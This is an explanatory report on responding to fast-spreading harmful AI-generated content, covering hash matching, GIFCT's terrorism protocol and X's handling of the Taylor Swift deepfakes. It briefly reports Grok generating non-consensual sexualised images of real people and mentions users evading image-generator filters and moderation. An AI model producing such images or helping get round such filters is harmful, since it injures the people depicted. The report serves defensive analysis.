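# Incident response for harmful AI-generated content that spreads fast across platforms

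## How AI-generated content spreads and what responders can do

Incident response for harmful AI-generated content means trying to limit the damage after a fake image, video or voice recording begins to circulate. This content includes sexual images of real people made without their consent, cloned voices of politicians, and invented footage of wars. No single organisation controls the whole path from the AI system to the viewer. A model provider (the company that runs or releases the AI system) can stop further output, and a platform (a service where people post or share content) can remove posts. Search engines affect what people find when they look up a name. Hash-sharing databases, which hold short digital fingerprints of known files, let one company recognise files that another has already found. Regulators can set deadlines and impose fines.

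### The path of one image

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes the four steps it used to take to make and spread a sexual fake of a real person: finding a capable tool, usually a "nudifier" app or a specially tuned model; uploading a photograph of the target; generating the fake in private; and posting it somewhere else. On X, where the chatbot Grok answers users in public threads, one request now does all of this, because the photograph is often already on the platform and Grok's reply is a public post. Fontana and colleagues examined roughly 50,000 conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok produced an image, and estimated that about 3% ended in a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent.

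The older route is easier to follow because different companies hold the image at different moments. Suppose someone asks an image generator for a nude picture of a local councillor. At that point only the model provider can act, by refusing the request, blocking the output or closing the account. If that person instead runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a home computer, no company sees the request.

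Once the maker posts the picture, the platform has a copy and can take it down. Followers reshare the post, which widens the audience, but there is still only one file on one platform. Then a viewer saves the picture and uploads it to a second platform. The first platform cannot remove that copy and may not know it exists. Other people create variants of the original by shrinking it, captioning it or pasting it into a video. Readers who have heard about the picture type the councillor's name into a search engine, which can drop the image from its results but cannot delete it from the site that hosts it. A hash-sharing database becomes useful once one company has identified the picture and added its fingerprint.

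It is hard to measure how often harmful material crosses from one platform to another. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, for 340 claims that had drawn corrections on X through Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate notes on misleading posts. They found 140 of the claims (41%) within about two weeks. The sample was small and left out claims that depended on images or video, so the figure is only weak evidence about fake pictures.

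Other companies can also have considerable leverage. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps eleven kinds of technology behind AI-generated intimate images, including app stores, advertising platforms, web hosts and payment processors. MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after an unnamed service provider cut it off. This kind of pressure works on a business or a website, but it seems poorly suited to stopping a single picture that is already spreading.

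Regulators are even less directly involved with individual files. Of the 63 US state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly target technology companies, while most of the others target individuals who create, solicit or share the images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, however, requires platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours.

### What each measure can stop

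Responders have seven main measures, and each leaves a gap.

| Measure | Who can take it | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabling a generation feature | Model provider | New output through that feature | Images already in circulation; output from other tools |
| Suspending an account | Model provider or platform | More requests or posts from that account | Copies that other people hold |
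| Takedown: removing a specific post or file | The platform hosting it | Further views of that post | Separate uploads, there or elsewhere |
| Hash matching at upload | Any platform with the relevant hashes | Known files and close copies, before they appear | Content that nobody has yet identified |
| Search block: returning no results for chosen terms | Platform | Discovery through those terms | Views through feeds, links and other search terms |
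| Reduced distribution: recommending or ranking a post less | Platform | Some of the spread to new viewers | Views by people who already follow the account or have the link |
| Labelling | Platform | Some belief and some resharing | The viewing itself |

Disabling a feature in one place may not remove it everywhere, because one model may power several apps and websites. Ding and colleagues recount that when X limited image generation by the Grok chatbot to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that free users could still generate images through the Grok website and phone app. Open-weight models are even harder to withdraw. In April 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that depict real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another model-hosting site.

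Search engines can remove a result, but this doesn't remove the underlying page. According to Google's *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, when the person shown in an image successfully requests its removal, Google also removes any duplicates it finds and tries to filter explicit results from similar searches about that person. People can submit several images in one form, according to Google's *A simpler way to remove explicit images from Search*. These measures reduce the work of reporting every copy, but victims still have to find the first one.

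The evidence for labelling is unusually good. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts on X in 2023 for which users had proposed notes. They compared the 6,757 posts that received a visible note with weighted combinations of similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, posts gained 46.1% fewer reposts than they otherwise would have. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only 11.6%, which implies that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

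Views fell by 13.5% after the note, much less than reposts, so a label does little for the councillor, who is harmed when people see the picture, whether or not they believe it. A label may still be a reasonable response to a fake that does harm by deceiving people, such as an invented explosion.

Takedowns and suspensions have an advantage over labels because they don't depend on how viewers react. But they also raise concerns about censorship, and a mistaken removal does more harm than a mistaken label. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that earlier modelling work favoured combining mild and strict measures for this reason, while treating removal as the legal requirement for clearly illegal content.

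### The response clock

Five moments mark the course of an incident.

- Publication: the content first appears where other people can see it.
- Detection: a user, a journalist or an automated system recognises it as harmful.
- Notice: a report reaches a company that can act. If a platform's own software finds the content, detection and notice coincide.
- First action: a responder takes any of the measures above.
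- Containment: new copies and new views have dwindled to very little. Nobody sees every copy, so this moment is usually an estimate.

A platform can look much faster or slower depending on when the measurement starts. Imagine that the councillor picture goes up at 9:00, someone reports it at 15:00, and the platform removes it at 16:00. The platform can truthfully report a response time of one hour, but the takedown delay, which runs from publication to removal, is seven hours. Truong and colleagues point out that platforms' transparency reports typically give the time from notice to action. That shows how responsive a platform is, but it leaves out the hours the content was online before anyone reported it.

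Delay in those first hours matters because a typical tweet gets most of its views early. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) found that the rate at which tweets appeared on users' screens peaked 72 seconds after posting, on average. The median tweet had half its views after about 80 minutes, and roughly 95% of tweets got almost no views after 24 hours. If the 9:00 post behaved like the median tweet, it had half its views by about 10:20. Posts that go viral probably keep getting views for longer. Arora and colleagues cite an estimate that reposts have an average half-life of 6.25 hours, and the same research found a median wait of 18.1 hours before a Community Note became visible.

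AI-generated images and videos seem to go viral more often than other misleading posts and wait longer for a first note. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts about misleading images and videos on X, and defined a viral post as one in the top 1% for engagement that month. AI-generated images appeared among viral posts 1.56 times as often as their overall share would predict, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as often. The median wait for someone to propose a first note was 11.7 hours for AI-generated images and 11.3 for AI-generated videos, compared with 9.4 and 9.1 hours for genuine images and videos with false captions. Once someone had written a note, raters were more likely to reach agreement if the post was AI-generated, especially if it was a video. This suggests that the main delay is in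 noticing the fakes.

Reporting content to a platform can also fail to get it removed. Fontana and colleagues describe an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such content led to fast removals. A victim who picks the wrong form may therefore wait for weeks, even though the deadline for removal appears to be running.

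### How a hash recognises a copy

A hash is a short string of digits that software computes from a file. Companies can exchange and compare hashes without sharing the harmful file itself. The two broad kinds of hash suit different tasks.

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, changes completely if even one pixel changes. Two files with the same exact hash are almost certainly identical, so false matches are very rare. But when a service recompresses a picture on upload, the new file has a different hash even though it looks the same, so the method misses it.

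A perceptual hash stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes a simple version. Software turns the image grey, shrinks it, and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness within each square, then writes a 1 if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares or a 0 if it is darker. The resulting 25 digits capture the rough pattern of light and dark, which resizing or recompressing the image barely changes.

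PDQ, a widely used perceptual hash, applies a more refined version of this idea. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced its public release, together with a related method for video. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, outline the steps:

1. The software averages small regions of the image to reduce it in size.
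2. It rewrites the reduced image as a combination of wave patterns, using a standard operation called the discrete cosine transform, and obtains a grid of 16 by 16 values.
3. Each of the 256 values becomes a 1 if it is above the median of the grid, and a 0 otherwise. Those 256 bits are the hash.
4. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count is the Hamming distance.

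Two copies of the same picture should have a distance close to 0. Two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits, because each bit has about an even chance of matching. The recommended cut-off for a match is 31 differing bits or fewer, according to documentation on pkg.go.dev, an index of open-source code, that quotes the PDQ specification. Dalins and colleagues give it as 30. For a reasonably detailed image the two cut-offs are equivalent, because the median splits the hash into equal numbers of 1s and 0s, and two such hashes can differ only in an even number of bits.

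In the councillor's case, the platform has removed the picture and stored its hash. A second user uploads a copy that a messaging app has shrunk and recompressed. Its hash differs from the stored one in 12 bits, which is under the threshold of 31, so the system can stop the upload before anyone sees it. A third user asks the same image generator for another nude picture of the councillor. The face is the same, but the pose, lighting and background are new. The hash differs in 126 bits, about as many as for two photographs of unrelated subjects, so the system lets the picture through.

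Tests on real photographs support this arithmetic. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022) tested PDQ and five other methods on a million images. The PDQ hashes of unrelated pairs differed by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the cut-off is almost twelve standard deviations below the average. Heavy recompression changed an image's hash by only 2 or 3 bits on average, enlarging the image by half changed it by 6, and shrinking it to a tiny thumbnail changed it by 18. Speed is not a major obstacle either, since Dalins and colleagues computed most PDQ hashes within about 0.08 seconds each on an ordinary laptop.

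Individual results can differ widely from the average. Among 250,000 recompressed images in McKeown and Buchanan's test, the worst was 114 bits from its original, far beyond any usable threshold. In about 50 million comparisons of randomly paired images, the closest pair differed by only 10 bits, which a PDQ system would have treated as a match. That pair may have been two nearly identical shots, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more unrelated pictures. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) recommend that people review possible matches. That seems right for borderline cases, though it adds some delay before the first action.

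### Variants and new generations

When an incident involves a single fixed video, hash matching improves as the incident goes on. Reviewers add the original's hash to a shared database, then add hashes of altered copies that the matching missed, and every participating platform can use each new hash. Uploaders can keep producing variants, but all of them derive from footage that has already been identified. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a shared hash database for terrorist material, and StopNCII lets adults submit hashes of their own intimate images.

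A newly generated image has no earlier version in the database to match. Perceptual hashing compares whole images and does not identify who or what is in them. In Ofcom's example, it should not match two very different pictures of the same hamburger, but it may well match two very similar pictures of different hamburgers. A hundred new pictures of the councillor therefore have to be detected individually, and the response time for each is counted separately.

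A variant and a new generation can be hard to tell apart. Grok's users often edit an existing photograph, changing the clothes or the pose but leaving much of the scene unchanged. Two such edits of the same photograph might resemble each other enough to match, but neither McKeown and Buchanan nor Dalins and colleagues tested AI edits of this kind, so relying on a match would be unwise.

Platforms can also use software that classifies content without needing a known original for comparison. Chrysidis and colleagues tested several detectors on images from X and found that they became worse at telling AI-generated images from authentic ones as the generators improved. Provenance data, which is stored in a file and records how it was made, can help if it is still in the file. Even if a platform could identify every AI-generated image, it would still have to decide which ones are harmful, since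 most are not.

The model provider is the responder best placed to stop more harmful pictures from being generated. If it runs the model on its own servers, it may also have records of what else the same account produced, including pictures that have not reached any platform yet. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the provider can't stop them from generating pictures and has no record of what they make, so platforms have to find each new picture as it appears.

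## The Christchurch attack video and the terrorism hash-sharing protocol

On 15 March 2019, a man livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The video was not made with AI, but it prompted technology companies to develop their most elaborate joint procedure for handling a harmful file that is spreading across many services at once. GIFCT, the industry body that runs the shared hash database for terrorist material, has since used versions of this procedure after attacks in more than twenty countries.

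Attack videos are close to an ideal case for hash sharing because all copies of a video come from one recording, and companies broadly agree that a murderer's footage of the killing is harmful. AI-generated fakes often lack one or both of these advantages, so GIFCT's results are probably near the best that hash sharing could achieve with them.

### From Christchurch to Buffalo

GIFCT started in 2017 with four member companies. Its database originally held only images and videos from organisations on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. The Christchurch attacker belonged to no such organisation, so his video did not qualify. On the day of the attack, GIFCT decided to give the video its own label, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*. In 2019 GIFCT also widened the rules to cover livestreams and recordings made by attackers.

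The written procedure that followed was the Content Incident Protocol. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, an incident had to meet four conditions:

1. A terrorist, violent extremist or mass-violence event had taken place in the real world.
2. The perpetrator or an accomplice had livestreamed or recorded video.
3. The video showed murder or attempted murder.
4. The video was circulating on members' platforms, or so widely elsewhere that it seemed certain to reach them.

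GIFCT first tested the protocol in September 2019 at the headquarters of Europol, the EU's police agency, where company representatives, police and government officials worked through an invented attack in six parts. It first activated the protocol for a real attack on 9 October, at 1:09 p.m. US Eastern time, after an attacker livestreamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. A second exercise followed in Wellington that December.

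The attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022 was a harder test. The attacker livestreamed it, as the Christchurch attacker had, but by then the companies had a procedure, inclusion rules and some practice. GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. that day. By the end of 2025 the database held 46,280 hashes under the Buffalo label, about half the 90,772 for Christchurch.

The smaller number may reflect an improvement, but it could also mean that fewer people altered the video or that members submitted fewer of the copies they found. The Buffalo count does show that an incident continues after the livestream ends, because people keep uploading saved copies.

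People can also keep altering copies for years. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 policy brief by GIFCT staff members Saltman and Gilmour, describes versions of the Christchurch video with cartoon "minions" laid over the victims. It gives these versions as an example of people using generative AI to get terrorist content past moderation, and notes that the change also makes the attack look like a game. A perceptual hash may still match such a version if enough of each frame is unchanged.

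### How a hash enters the database

Suppose a user posts an attacker's video on one member's platform and another user later uploads a copy to a second. GIFCT and its 2025 report describe the process as follows:

1. The first company identifies the video as terrorist or violent extremist content.
2. It computes a hash. The database accepts both exact and perceptual hashes.
3. If the video meets GIFCT's inclusion rules, the company adds the hash to the database. It attaches labels for the type of content, any terrorist organisation behind it and the behaviour involved, such as glorifying an attack or recruiting. It shares no user data.
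4. The second company hashes the new upload and checks the result against the database.
5. If the hashes match, the second company flags the upload for human review, confirms the match, and decides what to do under its own policies.

GIFCT can also create hashes itself. But adding a hash does not remove content from any platform, and GIFCT does not tell members how to treat a match.

Leaving the decision to each company makes sense because members run different services, from social networks to file storage, and define terrorism slightly differently. The same clip can also appear in a news report and in a post that praises the killer. A hash cannot distinguish the two because it describes only the file, not the post around it. Independent decisions also limit the damage from a mistaken hash, which would otherwise lead every member to remove legitimate content at once.

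The drawback is uneven enforcement. One member can delete a video within minutes while another is still reviewing it or has decided to leave it up with a warning. GIFCT restricts the database to members that have signed an information-sharing agreement, so sites outside the system cannot use it. An uploader can therefore keep a copy available on a single non-member site and post links to it.

### The three activation types

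The database runs continuously, while GIFCT activates its Incident Response Framework for particular attacks. The framework began with the Content Incident Protocol and later gained two more activation types. In *GIFCT Launches Updated Incident Response Framework*, GIFCT (2025) announced that it was replacing all three with new ones. The new types are not ranked by severity, and depend on what the attacker did online and how much responders know.

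| Activation type | When GIFCT uses it | Who authorises it | What members share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perpetrator Content Incident | The attacker or an accomplice produced content directly related to the attack, such as a livestream | GIFCT's Operating Board and, as needed, its Executive Director | Hashes of the content, along with updates about the attack |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker had a significant online presence but produced no media as part of the attack | GIFCT's public description specifies no approver | Information about the attacker's online activity and tactics |
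| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | GIFCT's public description specifies no approver | Updates and support; GIFCT can switch to another type as facts emerge |

The stricter approval for a Perpetrator Content Incident makes sense because this is the only type that opens the database to footage of a new attack. It also adds a multi-step decision before the first hash can be shared, and a video by a lone attacker with no recognisable extremist affiliation may have no other way into the database. GIFCT reduces the delay by starting to exchange information with members before any activation, and a platform can remove the video under its own rules without waiting for the Board.

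After an attack in Montreal in June 2026, GIFCT activated a Perpetrator Content Incident at 5:38 a.m. on 23 June, according to its *Incident Response* (2026). It alerted all its members, the Canadian government and its own Independent Advisory Committee, and let members share hashes of the attacker's video and images. It issued a public notice at 9:30 a.m. GIFCT closed the incident at 4:07 p.m. the next day, about 34 and a half hours after activation, citing the time that had passed and members' reports on how often people were still trying to upload new versions. Members had added about six visually distinct items to the database.

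GIFCT's public log lists the attack under 22 June. If the attack happened on that date, activation came at least five and a half hours later. Posts tend to collect their views early, so a video posted during the attack could have reached much of its audience before the first hash was shared. It is unclear how much of that audience it had reached by then, because the summary gives no view counts or removal times, and members may well have acted earlier on their own.

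### What the numbers measure

At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images, 79,000 videos and some 200 texts), or roughly six hashes per item. Some of the extra hashes come from altered copies, and a company may also compute more than one kind of hash for the same file.

GIFCT (2025) also reported about 408,000 distinct items in its *Annual and Transparency Report 2024*. The database therefore grew by about 123,500 hashes during 2025 with almost no change in the number of distinct items. Most of the growth seems to have come from new versions of items already in the database, although members also delete hashes, which could offset some new items in the count.

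Only about 13% of the hashes carry a label for a particular attack, and a few attacks dominate even that group:

| Attack | What the attacker released | Hashes at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Udaipur, India, June 2022 | Recorded video of a killing | 119,764 |
| Christchurch, New Zealand, March 2019 | Livestream | 90,772 |
| Buffalo, US, May 2022 | Livestream | 46,280 |
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | Livestream | 32,258 |
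| Odintsovo, Russia, December 2025 | Livestream | 6,652 |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Livestream | 99 |
| Perry, US, January 2024 | Livestream | 41 |
| Louisville, US, April 2023 | Livestream | 3 |

The four largest labels account for about 95% of all the hashes tied to attacks. Udaipur has some 40,000 times as many hashes as Louisville, but these counts don't measure how well platforms responded. Louisville's three hashes could mean that platforms removed the video before anyone copied it, that the video attracted little interest, or that most members who found copies didn't submit them. Udaipur's large total could reflect very wide circulation, thorough work by one or two companies, or both. Odintsovo's total is striking because it accumulated within about two weeks, but it doesn't show how many people saw the video.

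GIFCT's activation figures also measure effort. During 2025, GIFCT and its members alerted one another to 113 incidents of offline violence, and GIFCT activated the framework for 14 of them. Only the attacks in Pirkkala and Odintsovo led to hash sharing. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists another 21 activations in 2026 up to 2 October: seven Perpetrator Content Incidents, six Digital Footprint Incidents and eight Incident Advisories. Three of the seven Perpetrator Content Incidents came within eight days in September, after attacks in Zagreb, Banga (Philippines) and Rome.

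GIFCT activated the procedure seven times in nine months, compared with twice in all of 2025. This may be because more attackers are filming themselves, or because GIFCT is more willing to activate it under the new framework. Under either explanation, the increase doesn't show whether fewer people are seeing the videos.

Estimating exposure would require the time each video first appeared, the time the first hash was shared, the number of uploads that platforms blocked, and the number of views that copies received before removal. Even these figures would leave out non-member sites. Some of this is feasible. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) proposes tracking the time taken to act on content or accounts, the time taken to activate the framework, and the number of hashes added. The time taken to act is the most informative of these, especially if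 it is measured from publication, but the number of hashes is much easier to produce.

### Would a fake attack video qualify?

GIFCT gives less weight to whether footage is AI-generated than to who made it. Saltman and Gilmour describe GIFCT's work with members to stop harmful content as "agnostic of how the content was generated". The inclusion rules in GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) don't mention AI. Content qualifies if a terrorist entity on the UN sanctions list produced it, if a perpetrator or accomplice created it in an attack that led to the relevant kind of activation, or if it meets a set of behavioural criteria.

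The behavioural criteria are narrower than the name suggests. The content must come from a non-governmental producer, carry a visible or textual sign of affiliation, such as a logo or slogan, and call for violence. The group or movement behind it must hold a hate-based ideology. The content must also belong to one of a few categories, mainly attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications and certain web links.

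If Islamic State published an AI-generated video of an attack that never happened, the video should qualify under these rules because its producer is on the sanctions list. If an attacker used AI to edit his own footage, that footage should also qualify once GIFCT activates a Perpetrator Content Incident. But if someone with no link to a real attack generated a convincing video of it to gain followers, the video seems to fall outside all three routes, even if millions of people believed it. Its maker would be neither a perpetrator nor an accomplice, and it would contain no extremist logo or call to violence. An anonymous user's video of an invented attack is even less likely to qualify, because there is no real event for GIFCT to respond to.

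Some cases are harder to classify. Saltman and Gilmour report deepfakes in Indonesia that reanimate the Bali bombers to urge viewers to carry out attacks. The videos call for violence, but the men shown in them didn't make them. Whether the videos qualify would depend on who made them and whether they carry an extremist group's marks.

The gap is in the rules, since hashing works on copies of a fake video just as it does on copies of a real one. GIFCT has changed its rules before, creating a label for the Christchurch video, which its existing categories did not cover. A similar label for confirmed fakes of real attacks would let companies use each other's findings.

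There is a serious argument against including AI-generated fakes in GIFCT's hash-sharing database. In the first hours after an attack, a fake can be hard to tell from a bystander's footage, and a hash added in error could suppress evidence of a real crime on many platforms. Establishing that a video came from the attacker is usually easier. If GIFCT did accept fakes, it would probably have to wait for firm confirmation and would lose much of the speed that makes the database useful.

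According to GIFCT's *Year Four Working Groups*, the 2024 review of the incident framework was to assess synthetic content alongside other material and recommend updates. In *GIFCT Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs*, GIFCT (2025) reported "widespread concerns" about a possible rise in AI-generated content around terrorist attacks and said these had informed the discussions. The revised framework still has no activation type for fabricated footage. The closest is an Incident Advisory, which GIFCT designed for situations where the facts are unclear, but it doesn't open the database. GIFCT issued one after the Sydney attack of 14 December 2025. Fake images about that attack are discussed later, in connection with Bondi.

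The AI working group that met in 2025 focused instead on what terrorists themselves can do with AI. Its report for GIFCT, *AI Threats and Opportunities* (2025), covers nine threats, including help with planning attacks, mass production of propaganda and chatbots that draw vulnerable people towards violence. It notes that attackers in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala had reportedly used AI in planning or developing ideas. This focus on terrorists does not easily cover opportunists who fake an attack for attention.

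The group's main near-term proposal was a shared knowledge hub where members could track threats, exchange warning signs and test scenarios, with an initial dataset organised by the incident framework. In the medium term, it wanted a privacy-preserving way to trace how campaigns move between platforms. Both could help responders notice an AI-generated fake sooner. But the report does not propose adding fabricated attack footage to the hash database, so a platform that identified such a fake would still need another way to share the file's hash.

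The group also acknowledged in its overview of mitigations that model providers' safeguards can rarely prevent determined misuse, and that some models, including open-source ones, lack adequate protections.

### X leaves and Anthropic joins

GIFCT gained seven members in 2025 and ended the year with 39, but it lost X, one of its founders. GIFCT says X left to focus on its internal trust and safety work. X was on the list of companies using the database, or preparing to use it, at the end of 2024 but not a year later.

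The effect on any particular incident is hard to measure. X can still match hashes against its own lists. But only members can access GIFCT's database, so X no longer receives new hashes through it or contributes those it finds first. This matters because breaking news, real and false, spreads publicly and fast on X. X participated in GIFCT's 2025 working groups, and GIFCT says it hopes to keep collaborating, but neither gives X live access to the database during an attack.

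Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, joined in the same year as TikTok, Snap, Roblox, GitHub, SoundCloud and 4D Hype. None of the seven appears on GIFCT's end-of-2025 list of companies using or connecting to the database. This is unsurprising for Anthropic, because GIFCT says the listed companies focus mainly on content that users post, and a chatbot provider has less use for a hash of an attack video than a social network does.

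A model provider could make better use of the other information that GIFCT distributes. If an attacker's slogans, online aliases or manifesto start circulating, the provider could look for requests to translate, imitate or glorify them and adjust its filters. It might also have records of the attacker's earlier conversations with its model, which no platform would see. GIFCT membership gives an AI company a way to contact the platforms during an attack, while the Frontier Model Forum connects AI developers with one another. The hash database has not been extended to model outputs since Anthropic joined, and GIFCT's rules would exclude most harmful outputs anyway because they are unrelated to terrorism.

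### Human rights and transparency

A shared database can spread errors as efficiently as good information. Outsiders have little chance of spotting the errors, because GIFCT doesn't hold the original files and nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. This protects privacy, as GIFCT points out, but it also means that a researcher can check whether a hash represents terrorist content only if the company that submitted it has kept the original and is willing to show it. Companies delete such files when their retention periods end, which GIFCT gives as one reason why members remove hashes.

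Members can agree or disagree with a hash's label and its inclusion in the database. At the end of 2025, as a year earlier, only about 2% of hashes had received any feedback. GIFCT says the vast majority of it expressed agreement. That is mildly reassuring, but members don't choose which hashes to comment on at random, so the agreement may not extend to the other 98%. GIFCT acknowledges barriers to participation and plans to examine members' needs in a new working group in 2026.

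Review is more important because of what the database contains. About 92% of hashes have a behavioural label, and roughly three quarters of those labels are for glorification of terrorist acts. Graphic violence accounts for 16%, recruitment and instruction for 6%, and imminent threats for 2%. Context probably matters most for glorification, since a journalist, a historian and a supporter might all post the same image.

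The database may also be skewed towards Islamist extremism. GIFCT acknowledges an "Islamist extremist-bias" in the wider counterterrorism field, and its own database began with a sanctions list limited to al-Qaida and Islamic State. In response, GIFCT has added attackers' recordings, manifestos and branded publications, including neo-Nazi material. This should broaden the coverage, but the breakdown GIFCT publishes is by behaviour and incident rather than ideology, so it is difficult to tell how much the balance has changed.

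Some of the pressure for openness has come from within GIFCT. According to its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024* (2025), the committee issued 31 recommendations. Their goals included greater transparency between the committee, GIFCT and the Operating Board, and stronger governance of the Board. The committee praised GIFCT's progress on many of them, including its use of the incident framework outside the United States. A separate working group, led by terrorism researchers at the START consortium, reviewed the database's inclusion criteria in 2024 and recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT said it would implement the group's recommendations during 2025.

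GIFCT has also expanded its Operating Board to include two elected members, Discord and Twitch, in line with an early human-rights assessment. It requires every member to make a public commitment to human rights, and after each Perpetrator Content Incident it holds a debriefing that includes governments and civil society groups. These measures give outsiders more opportunity to question decisions, but companies still make the decisions and hold the evidence.

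GIFCT's public records of activations are also inconsistent. Its report for 2024 lists activations for Mumbai in February and Aleppo in December that are missing from its current log. The log also dates the attack in Eskişehir, Türkiye, to 21 August 2024, nine days after the activation date given on GIFCT's Content Incident Protocol page. These dates therefore can't be used to calculate the response time.

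## The Taylor Swift deepfakes of January 2024 and X's search block

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one post got tens of millions of views before the company removed it. X was still a member of GIFCT at the time, but GIFCT's incident procedure is for terrorist and violent content, so X had to find its own response. It deleted posts and suspended accounts, then took the unusual step of blocking searches for Swift's name. For about two days, most people who searched for it got an error message.

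### From a message board to 45 million views

The images were online for more than two weeks before most people heard of them. The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024) gives the early dates, which come mostly from Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks.

- 6 January: A sexually explicit AI-generated image of Swift appeared in a thread on the message board 4chan. Users there were competing to get sexual pictures of famous women past the filters of image generators.
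- 15 January: A website known for sexualised pictures of celebrities posted the Swift images, according to the Daily Mail.
- 17 January: The images reached the messaging app Telegram.
- 18 January: They appeared on X.
- 24 January, a Wednesday: They went viral on X. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the technology site 404 Media, which found that someone had posted the same images a day earlier in a Telegram group devoted to abusive pictures of women.
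- 25 January: X removed the most-viewed post after about 17 hours and suspended the account behind it.
- 27 January: Searches for Swift's name on X produced an error message, CTV News reported.
- 29 January: X restored the searches on Monday evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taylor Swift searches return to X after temporary block* (2024).

Ben Decker of Memetica, a threat intelligence company, also supports the first date. He said that one of the images that later went viral was online by 6 January, according to The New Daily's *X pauses some Swift searches as deepfake images spread*. He traced the images to a campaign on fringe platforms that had begun the year before. If Graphika's date for X is also right, X had about six days to notice the images between their first appearance and the surge. 4chan was unlikely to help, since its sitewide rules did not specifically prohibit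 explicit AI-generated images of real adults.

Reported view counts vary. The Verge, as quoted by Platformer, reported that one post had more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts. The news agency AFP reported 47 million views in *‘Taylor Swift’ searches blocked on X after AI porn outrage*. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reported 27 million views and more than 260,000 likes in 19 hours. The journalists may have checked the counts at different times or looked at different posts. None of these figures is a number of people, since one person can view a post several times.

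All three reports agree that the images stayed up for most of a day. The post got 45 million views in 17 hours, an average of about 2.6 million an hour. If the views had arrived evenly, removing the post after three hours would have prevented about 37 million of them. They surely didn't arrive evenly, so the actual number could have been higher or lower, but a measure taken three days later probably couldn't have prevented as many.

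By the time X removed that post, other accounts had copied the images and people were posting new fakes. In some regions, X's trending list featured the phrase "Taylor Swift AI", which promoted the images to people who hadn't gone looking for them. Reality Defender, a company that detects deepfakes, found at least a couple of dozen distinct images, some of which also reached Facebook, according to the Associated Press' *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024).

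Hash matching could easily have handled a couple of dozen images and caught most copies at upload. X said its teams were "actively removing all identified images" but didn't explain how they were looking for copies.

X was poorly placed to remove the images quickly. Platformer pointed out that X allows consensual pornography, so its moderators could not simply remove every nude picture. According to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*, the company had also reportedly laid off around 80% of its trust and safety engineers since Elon Musk bought it. Swift did have a kind of support that very few victims have. Her fans reported accounts in large numbers and posted ordinary pictures of her under #ProtectTaylorSwift to drown out the fakes. Some believed their reports had brought the images down.

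### What the block covered

Journalists tested the block as soon as they noticed it. The Verge's *X is blocking Taylor Swift searches... barely* (2024) described several ways around it, and other outlets found more. The Associated Press's *X pauses Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images spread* (2024) listed some of the blocked phrases. Newsday (2024) carried the agency's report on what still didn't work after X restored the searches.

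| Search on X | What users saw during the block | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor Swift, without quotation marks | Error message | The Verge, Associated Press |
| taylorswift | Error message | Associated Press |
| Taylor Swift AI | Error message, apparently still in place on 30 January | Associated Press, Newsday |
| "Taylor Swift", in quotation marks | Posts, including explicit fakes | Los Angeles Times |
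| Taylor AND Swift | Normal results | CTV News |
| Taylor AI Swift | Results | The Verge |
| Taylor Swift followed by some other words | Posts, including explicit fakes | Los Angeles Times |
| A blocked phrase, under the Media tab | Images | The Verge |

This pattern suggests that X blocked only a few exact phrases. Leaving the Media tab open was especially bad because the deepfakes were images, which that tab displays. Searches in quotation marks still returned explicit fakes on Monday afternoon, so after two days X had neither closed that gap nor removed all the images.

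The block also left the posts themselves in place, so people could still reach the images through their feeds or a direct link.

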